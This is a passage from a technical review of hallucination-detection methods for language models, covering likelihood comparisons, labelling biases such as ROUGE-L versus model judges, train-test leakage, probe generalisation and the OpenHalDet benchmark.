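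The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on general trivia and on questions about a set of articles and short books. They turned false statements from the rewarded reasoning into multiple-choice questions and checked how often the model picked the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. It rose by only 0.17 points for false statements from questions the model did not train on, so general changes during training don't explain the larger rise.

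Retracting a false statement barely changed how well the models memorised it. The effect was strongest on difficult questions and mostly lasted through a second round of training. When "None of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the false statement had been reinforced. The log-probability of the false statements also rose sharply, which suggests that the effect is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

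Atmakuru and Goyal did not test any hallucination detectors, so the consequences for detection are an inference. A detector based on likelihood should rate the reinforced false statements as less likely to be hallucinations, because their probability went up. If the model also repeats them more consistently, semantic entropy would fall. Spilled energy would fall too, unless the change in the level of the logits cancelled the drop in surprisal. But the same training also reinforces correct statements, and AUROC depends on how the scores of true and false statements compare. It would fall only if training made false statements look more familiar relative to true ones. Scoring the same true and false statements before and after training would show whether this happens.

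### Comparing two likelihoods of the same claim

Fluency matters less if a detector compares two probabilities that it affects equally. Srey and colleagues have a model score each claim twice. The first time, the claim follows a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:", and the second time "true" becomes "false". The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods of the claim $y$:

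$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{"true" prompt}) - \log q(y \mid \text{"false" prompt})$$

In practice they divide by the number of tokens and average over five differently worded pairs of prompts. The next table uses invented values to show how the subtraction can work.

| Claim | After "true" prompt | After "false" prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, fluent | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
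| Canberra, awkward | −5.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| Sydney, fluent | −2.1 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Sydney, awkward | −5.2 | −4.9 | −0.3 |

Each column of likelihoods ranks the fluent sentence about Sydney above the awkward one about Canberra. The difference between the columns ranks both Canberra sentences above both Sydney sentences, because the penalty for awkward wording is nearly the same in each column and mostly cancels.

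The paper also analyses this cancellation mathematically. Each log-likelihood differs from its ideal value by some error. If the two errors have the same average, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and the share of true claims is known, then

$$\text{calibration error} \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 0.35 when errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. The formula covers how well the scores work as probabilities, not how well they rank claims. The experiments matter more than the formula because whether the errors are that strongly correlated has to be measured.

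In those experiments, which used true and false statements in eight languages, the likelihood after the "true" prompt had an average AUROC of 0.63 and the likelihood after the "false" prompt 0.60. The difference between the two likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.69, a moderate gain. Asking the model directly whether a claim is true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" did equally well. The table shows how much the results depend on the language.

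| Language | Perplexity | Difference of likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Thai | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The subtraction can't recover knowledge that the model doesn't apply in a given language. Part of the problem in Hindi seems to be that the model has trouble accessing knowledge it has in English. Srey and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model, without truth labels, so that its scores for Hindi claims matched its scores for the English versions. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English.

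Post-training weakened this method as well. The average AUROC was 0.74 for base models and 0.65 for instruction-tuned models with their usual chat format. The subtraction also doesn't correct errors learned in training. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the "true" prompt should make that claim more likely. Widely known misconceptions may be an exception, because the training data probably includes articles that list them as false.

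### Other ways to remove fluency

A simpler correction subtracts the answer's *unconditional likelihood*, the probability the model assigns to the answer without the question. This removes the advantage of common phrases. But for an answer $A$ to a question $Q$, the result is the logarithm of $P(A \mid Q)/P(A)$, the ratio that determines how well the answer identifies its question. The correction therefore shares the weakness of methods that rebuild the question. In the earlier example with 100 equally common questions, "Canberra" and "Sydney" had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 as answers about Australia's capital and never occurred as answers to the other questions, so their unconditional probabilities are 0.006 and 0.003. Both ratios are 100, so the correction removes the only signal that favored the right answer, its higher probability given the question.

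A detector can also hold the wording fixed and change only the answer. Yeats and colleagues replaced the number in each answer with six nearby numbers, by adding or subtracting 1, 2 and 5. They then measured how far the original score $f$ was from the average $\mu$ of the six alternatives, in units of their standard deviation $s$:

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

If the answer 2438 has a hidden score of 2.0 and the alternatives average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 2438 is 3 standard deviations below their average, which suggests that it is correct. With all three subjects mixed, this comparison raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96, even for the smallest errors. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the attention score reached 0.89.

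The improvement is large, but the errors were planted, as in the spilled-energy sums. A model's own mistake might stand out from nearby alternatives just as a correct answer does. Using the method also requires knowing which words contain the answer and which alternatives to try. Suitable alternatives are easy to generate for a number but harder to choose for a name or an explanation.

Paraphrasing a question changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it can show whether a score depends on phrasing. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a direction in models' hidden states, which the paper treats as a sign of honesty, had a nearly perfect AUROC on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the paraphrase replaced words, restructured the sentence,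 or came from translating it into another language and back. Asking a question in several ways can also expose wrong answers that depend on the phrasing, but not the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found under every wording they tried.

Unfamiliar wording may also weaken the information about truth that a correction for fluency is meant to reveal, and very unfamiliar wording may leave little of it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes could adapt to the wording. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Across four families of models, the probes got worse as the perplexity of the altered statements rose. The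 decline also appeared when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain it.

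## How labels and test sets distort measured accuracy

Most AUROCs in this field come from the same procedure. Researchers collect questions that each have a short reference answer, such as "1813". A model answers the questions, and a labelling program compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct or false. The detector scores the same answers without access to the references, and the AUROC measures how well its scores match the labels. If a detector needs training, researchers train it on some of the labelled answers and test it on the rest. A fault at any of these steps can change the AUROC even when the detector stays the same.

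### Labels that count matching words

Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure from 2004 for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision $P$ is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall $R$ is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score combines them:

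$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. An $n$-word answer that contains a one-word reference has precision $P = 1/n$ and recall $R = 1$, so $F_1 = 2/(n+1)$. At a threshold of 0.3, no answer to such a question can pass if it is longer than five words. "The capital of Italy is Rome" has six words and scores 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

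The episodes example comes from *The Illusion of Progress*, in which Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured how much such labels matter. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct answer questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD without supporting passages. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, but the models often gave longer ones. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's Natural Questions answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

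The table gives the AUROC on Natural Questions of four detectors and of answer length used as a detector. EigenScore measures the spread of hidden states across several sampled answers, and effective rank does the same for a single answer.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
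| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beats all four detectors on both models. With the judge's labels, its score falls by 0.22 for Llama and 0.30 for Mistral, and semantic entropy scores highest. Perplexity's score on Mistral's answers falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the starting score.

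Better labels don't always lower the measured AUROC. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama rose from 0.769 to 0.832 under the judge's labels. Showing the models five example questions with short answers reduced the effect of the choice of labels, because the models' answers then looked more like the references. With these examples, perplexity on Llama's answers had an average AUROC of 0.78 across the three datasets with either kind of label. For Mistral, the average still fell from 0.777 to 0.635 under the judge's labels.

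Length predicts errors to some extent even with the judge's labels, because false answers tend to be longer. Averaged over the datasets, semantic entropy beat every length measure for both models, although Janiak and colleagues write that simple length measures can match or exceed it. Semantic entropy's lead over the best length measure was about 0.07 to 0.08 without example questions and only 0.02 with them, a small gain for a method that requires sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning.

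In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers added words but no information, yet it raised the measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The evidence in this study that the judge is more accurate than ROUGE-L is weaker than it looks. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.723, against 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The paper reports that the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed on these answers, but also that each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. These claims can't both be true, because if exactly one of the two methods flags each answer, the shares of hallucinations they catch must add up to 100%. Two other studies, with 450 and 900 answers, support the judge more strongly.

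### A bias shared by detector and label

Labels don't have to be perfect for a fair comparison. Suppose a labeller makes its mistakes at random, whatever the detector's score. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled false that really are false, $b$ the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $A$ the AUROC that perfect labels would give. The measured AUROC is then

$$0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

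With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but their ranking stays the same.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the order of detectors can change if the labeller's mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's score. In an extreme, invented example, half of the answers are true and half are long, with no connection between the two, and the labeller rejects every long answer.

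| Answers | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True and short | 25% | correct |
| True and long | 25% | false |
| False and short | 25% | false |
| False and long | 25% | false |

A detector that responds only to answer length does not measure truth, so its AUROC should be 0.5. With these labels it gets 0.83, because every answer labelled correct is short and two thirds of those labelled false are long. A detector that perfectly separates true answers from false ones also gets 0.83, so this test cannot distinguish the two detectors.

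Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in practice when they compared eight detection methods under seven labelling rules, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the labelling rule changed which methods ranked highest. Answer length was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the labels from language-model judges matched theirs most closely.

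The next metric, ROUGE-L recall, doesn't penalise long answers the way $F_1$ does, but an answer can score well by naming several candidates. For example, "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" has perfect recall if the reference is "Canberra".

Many detectors' scores vary with answer length, some strongly. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. Spilled energy may have a similar bias when it scores an answer by its worst token, because a longer answer has more tokens that could score badly.

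Chatterjee and colleagues tested energy scores using exact matching, which is stricter than ROUGE-L because a single extra word causes a correct answer to be labelled false. This may help explain their odd results for Gemma 2 9B Instruct on TriviaQA.

A trained detector can learn the labeller's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues trained and tested LOTUS on labels from ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity between texts. An answer counted as correct if it passed the threshold on either measure. Some of LOTUS's accuracy may therefore come from predicting which answers are worded like the reference answer.

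A language-model judge can also share a bias with the detector it is used to evaluate. If the same model judges the answers and forms part of the detector, for example by deciding which sampled answers match, its mistakes will affect both the labels and the detector's output. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the detector's measured performance, though they expect the effect to be limited when the judge makes few errors.

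### What the labeller counts as false

A judge also needs a definition of hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria that researchers often mix up. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. The two criteria give different labels when an answer adds a true claim that the reference doesn't support. In this example, the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra".

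| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | correct | correct |
| Canberra, founded in 1913 | hallucination | correct |
| Canberra, founded in 1850 | hallucination | hallucination |
| Sydney | hallucination | hallucination |

Penalising the model for adding a correct date makes little sense here, because it never saw the reference. Faithfulness is a sensible test for a summary, where the model is given the source text.

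The researchers put the same 300 questions to three small open models, and one person labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Seven language models then judged the same answers, with one prompt for faithfulness to the reference and another for factual correctness. The table shows how well five of the models agreed with the human labels on Mistral 7B's answers, which tended to be long.

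| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient with the same prompt, so using a strong model does not guarantee suitable labels. Llama 3 8B did worse with the correctness prompt because it missed 117 of the 153 false answers. To confirm that added detail caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues removed it from the answers. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

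ROUGE-L did poorly even with a tuned threshold, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47. The best thresholds were low, from 0.03 to 0.07. At those thresholds it mostly missed false answers, whereas at 0.3, in Janiak and colleagues' tests, its most common error was rejecting correct ones. Changing the threshold mainly trades one kind of error for the other. No automatic labeller matched the two people's agreement with each other, though GPT-5.4 came close on Llama's answers, with a kappa of 0.78.

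Valjakka and colleagues compared labels rather than detectors, so their results don't show how much any detector's AUROC would change. But added detail makes an answer longer, so a judge that penalises added detail will tend to label long answers as false. Replacing ROUGE-L with a language model may therefore leave some of the length bias unless the prompt also changes. Valjakka and colleagues classify the check in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments as reference faithfulness, because GPT-4 only decided whether an answer meant the same as the expected one.

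Test sets also need a rule for labeling refusals, because if refusals count as hallucinations, a detector can score well just by flagging them. OpenHalDet excludes refusals, but Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included example questions.

### Answers that the tested model did not write

Even with perfect labels, measured accuracy can be misleading if the test answers differ from those the detector would check in use. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that this mismatch explains much of the field's apparent progress. They ran 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of these on 11 other models, using six collections of labelled answers.

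They class four of the collections as teacher-forced: HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. In these, they write, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can respond to differences in wording. To measure this, they built a baseline that has no access to any model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}), \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

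Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The baseline's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The 0.98 is less damning than it sounds, because the baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in everyday use wouldn't have. The formula covers only hallucinated answers. If the baseline compares correct answers with the reference in the same way, and the correct answer is the reference, the similarity is exactly 1, and almost any false answer will score lower. The result would then show only that false answers use different words from the reference, not that a detector could tell false answers from correct ones by wording alone. If the prompt does contain the reference, a detector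 might use it, but researchers can prevent that by leaving it out.

A fairer baseline would use only the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested something close to this by training a detector on the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up for each token before any processing. These embeddings carry little information beyond which tokens the answer contains. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.88 for the best layer of the network. Most of the signal that the hidden states appeared to provide on that dataset was therefore available from the choice of words.

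Hussain and Kantarcioglu have more direct evidence from their own detector, DRIFT, a probe trained on how hidden states change between layers. On HaluEval, its AUROC fell from 0.96 on the original answers to 0.62 on fresh answers written by the model. This drop supports their argument, but other tables in the paper list DRIFT's score on the original answers as 0.91 and 0.64, and the paper doesn't reconcile these figures.

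The other two collections are HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, and RAGTruth, which tests whether answers agree with retrieved documents. The table shows some of the results on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a simple probe on the hidden state of the last token at one layer.

| Method | Trained on truth labels | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
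| DRIFT | yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Average log-probability | no | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text baseline | uses the reference | 0.77 | not applicable |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes work on HaluBench, that label-free methods such as HaloScope are near chance there, and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Their table only partly supports this. HaloScope scored 0.67 on HaluBench, which is weak but above chance. On RAGTruth, PRISM scored 0.39 and activation variance, a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, scored 0.78, both outside the stated range. The text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, which also suggests that the wording there contains clues to the labels, although a figure in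 the paper puts that baseline at about 0.50.

The paper describes HaloScope as scoring the reconstruction error from a truncated SVD, but HaloScope, which is Du and colleagues' method, doesn't do that. If the test followed the paper's description, the HaloScope result is evidence about reconstruction error, not HaloScope itself. It would also be one of the few direct tests of reconstruction error on a language model, and the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 on five of the collections.

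Who wrote the answers matters a great deal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call HaluBench and RAGTruth "live-generation" collections, in which the model responds freely, but all 12 models almost certainly read answers that other systems or people had written, which makes these tests teacher-forced too. The paper takes its labels from the collections, and those labels apply only to the answers that came with them. Both collections were also available by mid-2024, so Llama 3.3, which Meta released that December, can't have written their answers.

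Using prewritten text doesn't distort a detector's measured accuracy if the model reading the text also wrote it, because a model given the same prompt and answer computes essentially the same logits and hidden states as it did when writing. If the answer came from someone else, the reading model never had to recall or invent the facts in it, so its hidden states can't contain traces of that process. They can show only how the model processes the text as a reader. A chance-level score on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence about whether a detector would catch Llama 3.3's own errors, and a score of 0.91 on HaluBench doesn't show that it would.

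DRIFT's results on HaluBench are consistent with its probe responding mainly to features of the text that all the models read. Its AUROC was 0.90 for both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 72B, although the larger model must know far more. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, its AUROC was 0.59 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

Prewritten answer pairs are also an unfair test of methods that give one score per question. The TruthfulQA set has one true and one false answer for each of 817 questions. Semantic entropy gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC over the whole set must be exactly 0.5, even if it predicts the model's own errors very well.

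### Questions that appear in both training and test

The remaining problem affects only detectors that learn from labelled answers. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used 75% of the data for training. Researchers can divide such data by question, so that all ten answers stay together, or by answer, so that each one goes to either side at random. With a division by answer, the chance that a question ends up on both sides is

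$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

In their data, between 93% and 96% of the test questions also appeared in the training set. The test answers were new, but the detector had already learned from other answers to those questions. If a model usually gets a question wrong, a detector can flag its answers by recognising the question.

HARP's published code splits the data by answer, and ACT-ViT's code does so in a similar way. ACT-ViT applies a network design from image recognition to hidden states across layers and tokens. Sharma and colleagues tested both methods and their own, LOTUS, under each kind of split. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

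| Detector | Natural Questions, by question | Natural Questions, by answer | TriviaQA, by question | TriviaQA, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| LOTUS | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Splitting the data by answer instead of by question raised every score, by less than one point for ACT-ViT on TriviaQA and by 13.3 points for HARP on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, LOTUS and ACT-ViT were level with the question split, but LOTUS led by 8 points with the answer split. On TriviaQA, the answer split moved the lead from ACT-ViT to LOTUS. The question-split scores on Natural Questions are less certain because the test set had only about 280 correct answers and the results for LOTUS and ACT-ViT varied by 5 to 6 points between runs.

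Methods that don't learn from labelled answers, such as spilled energy and semantic entropy, gain nothing when the same questions appear in both the training and test sets. Dividing the data by answer allows this overlap, so it favours a probe in comparisons with these methods.

Even when the data is split by question, part of a detector's AUROC can come from recognising hard questions. On TruthfulQA, HARP scored 0.78 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.68 for both models when Sharma and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

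Overlap between training and test data can also lower a score. Activation variance had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest this is because models repeat popular myths with little variation, but the split may also explain it. The method samples its ten answers from the question alone, so the true and false answers in each pair would give the probe identical inputs with opposite labels. If one answer is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the question will get the test answer wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that their split kept the balance of labels but don't mention keeping pairs together.

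### Controls for a credible test

- **The tested model writes the answers.** Labels should apply to those answers and not to text that came with the dataset. PARALLAX shows how easily the two get confused.
- **The labels have a stated meaning.** The judge's prompt should say whether an answer may add true details that the reference lacks. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, this choice mattered more for GPT-5.4 than which answers it was judging.
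- **People check a random sample of the labels.** The sample should include answers on which automatic labellers agree, since Janiak and colleagues' check is hard to interpret without knowing how many it contained.
- **The judge plays no part in the detector.** Santilli and colleagues explain how a shared model could inflate the result.
- **Answer length appears as a baseline.** Janiak and colleagues' results show that a detector can look impressive and still lose to a word count.
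- **So does a classifier that reads only the answer's text.** It must not use the reference, as the PARALLAX baseline does. Sharma and colleagues' result with input embeddings shows how much such a classifier might achieve.
- **All answers to a question stay on the same side of the split.** Sharma and colleagues' comparison of true and false answers to the same question is a useful addition.

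## Performance on new tasks, added value and alarm thresholds

OpenHalDet, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in June 2026, meets several of the conditions for a credible test. The models wrote the answers themselves, and the benchmark compares all detectors on the same answers and labels. The main experiments use the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The 17 datasets include trivia, summaries, computer programs and calls to software tools.

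### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The table gives AUROC by task for Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA, MIND, SEP and PRISM are probes on hidden states.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | HaloScope | SAPLMA | MIND | SEP | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
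| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Maths | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tool calls | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The probes do best on most tasks, but each had the advantage of training on labelled answers to 60% of the questions in the same dataset. Kossen and colleagues designed one of them, SEP, to predict semantic entropy, but here it was trained on truth labels instead. The table therefore shows how well probes perform when labelled answers from the same task are available. Perplexity needs no labels and still came close on several tasks.

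The rankings change with the model as well as the task. The next table averages over all 17 datasets.

| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | HaloScope | SAPLMA | MIND | SEP | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
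| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

SEP is among the best detectors on Llama 3.1 8B but does worse than perplexity on the smaller Llama model. Simpler methods also did better than the probes on some tasks. On code written by Llama 3.2 3B, asking the model whether its answer was correct scored 0.77, higher than every probe. On maths answered by Qwen3 14B, the average log-likelihood of sampled answers scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best probe.

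Semantic entropy does much worse here than in the *Nature* paper, possibly in part because of the implementation, which weights each sampled answer by a softmax over the answers' log-likelihoods. If these are totals for whole answers, as this paper's description suggests, one long answer can take nearly all the weight. Two maths solutions with log-likelihoods of −20 and −30 would get weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the entropy would be close to zero even if they reached different results. Farquhar and colleagues averaged log-likelihoods over tokens, which largely avoids the problem. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, semantic entropy scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on the four models.

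The HaloScope figures need checking too. The two Llama models have identical figures, down to the last reported digit, on nine of the 17 datasets, which is very unlikely for models that wrote different answers.

The protocol also inflates the results of weak detectors. Li and colleagues use the full test set to decide whether high or low values of each score count as suspect, and no AUROC in their tables is below 0.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the HumanEval programming dataset has only 33 test answers. Random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 on them, because chance deviations in either direction raise the AUROC above 0.5.

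OpenHalDet doesn't include InterrogateLLM or any energy method, such as the plain energy score, spilled energy or Semantic Energy. The benchmark therefore can't show how these methods compare with perplexity on the same answers, or whether spilled energy's results would again differ as much between tasks as Minut and colleagues found. Even if the benchmark had included the energy score, its rule for choosing a score's direction would have hidden the reversals that Chatterjee and colleagues found.

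The methods differ more clearly in running time than in accuracy. Processing 100 examples with Llama 3.2 3B took 4.5 seconds for perplexity and 444 seconds for semantic entropy, most of which went to generating extra answers.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe trained on one dataset may have learned something specific to that dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth, which mixes answering questions, summarising, and describing structured data in words. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data descriptions but only about half of its other responses.

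The researchers wrote a "detector" that flags every data description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP. ReDeEP estimates how much an answer draws on the supplied documents versus the model's own knowledge. Within each task, its token-level version scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data descriptions. Most of that version's overall 0.73 could therefore come from telling the tasks apart, which is easy to do from hidden states: a simple probe recognised the data descriptions perfectly.

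They then took detectors fitted to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

All five perform close to chance on SQuAD. ReDeEP doesn't train on labels the way a probe does, but someone must tune its settings. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

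But the threshold may explain part of this failure. For the logistic regression and the random forest, the reported AUROC almost always equals the average of the recall for false answers and the recall for correct ones, which is what AUROC reduces to when it is computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If all the scores rise above the threshold on a new dataset, every verdict becomes "false" and the result is 0.5, even if false answers still score higher than correct ones. The sparse-autoencoder classifier shows the same pattern, flagging every answer and getting exactly 0.5 in five of six tests across RAGTruth tasks. SAPLMA's figures don't have this problem but are still poor, so at least some detectors do fail to transfer.

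### Probing a model that only reads the answer

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for one kind of hallucination. It applies the probe to a second model, the *observer*, which reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer but generates no text. The answer can come from any model, including a closed one.

The method averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer. It then rescales each dimension, keeps the 512 directions along which the data vary most, and fits a logistic regression to 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers. All the steps before the final sigmoid function are linear, so the finished probe is one weighted sum of the averaged hidden state $h$:

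$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters achieved AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth's test answers. The task shortcut explains little of this performance. The largest observer's AUROC averaged 0.86 within tasks, compared with 0.89 for all tasks together.

The probe also worked on answers from a model that was missing from its training data. RAGTruth has answers from six models, and leaving one of them out of training lowered the probe's score by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, so a current model's answers could differ more from the training data than the left-out model's answers did.

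The four probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval. Without further training, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. These scores are well above those in Dubanowska and colleagues' study. However, the question-answering scores may partly depend on how the answers are worded, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector lost much of its accuracy on HaluEval when a model wrote new answers.

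Asking the observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry information that the observers' verdicts don't. But the comparison favours the probe, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the observers got a single untuned prompt.

An observer can do this job because it only has to check whether an answer is faithful to a document it can read. Without a document, it would have to know the facts itself. When the researchers trained the probes on questions without source text, the AUROC on RAGTruth fell to between 0.64 and 0.72, although other differences in set-up contributed to the drop.

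### What hidden states add to the output

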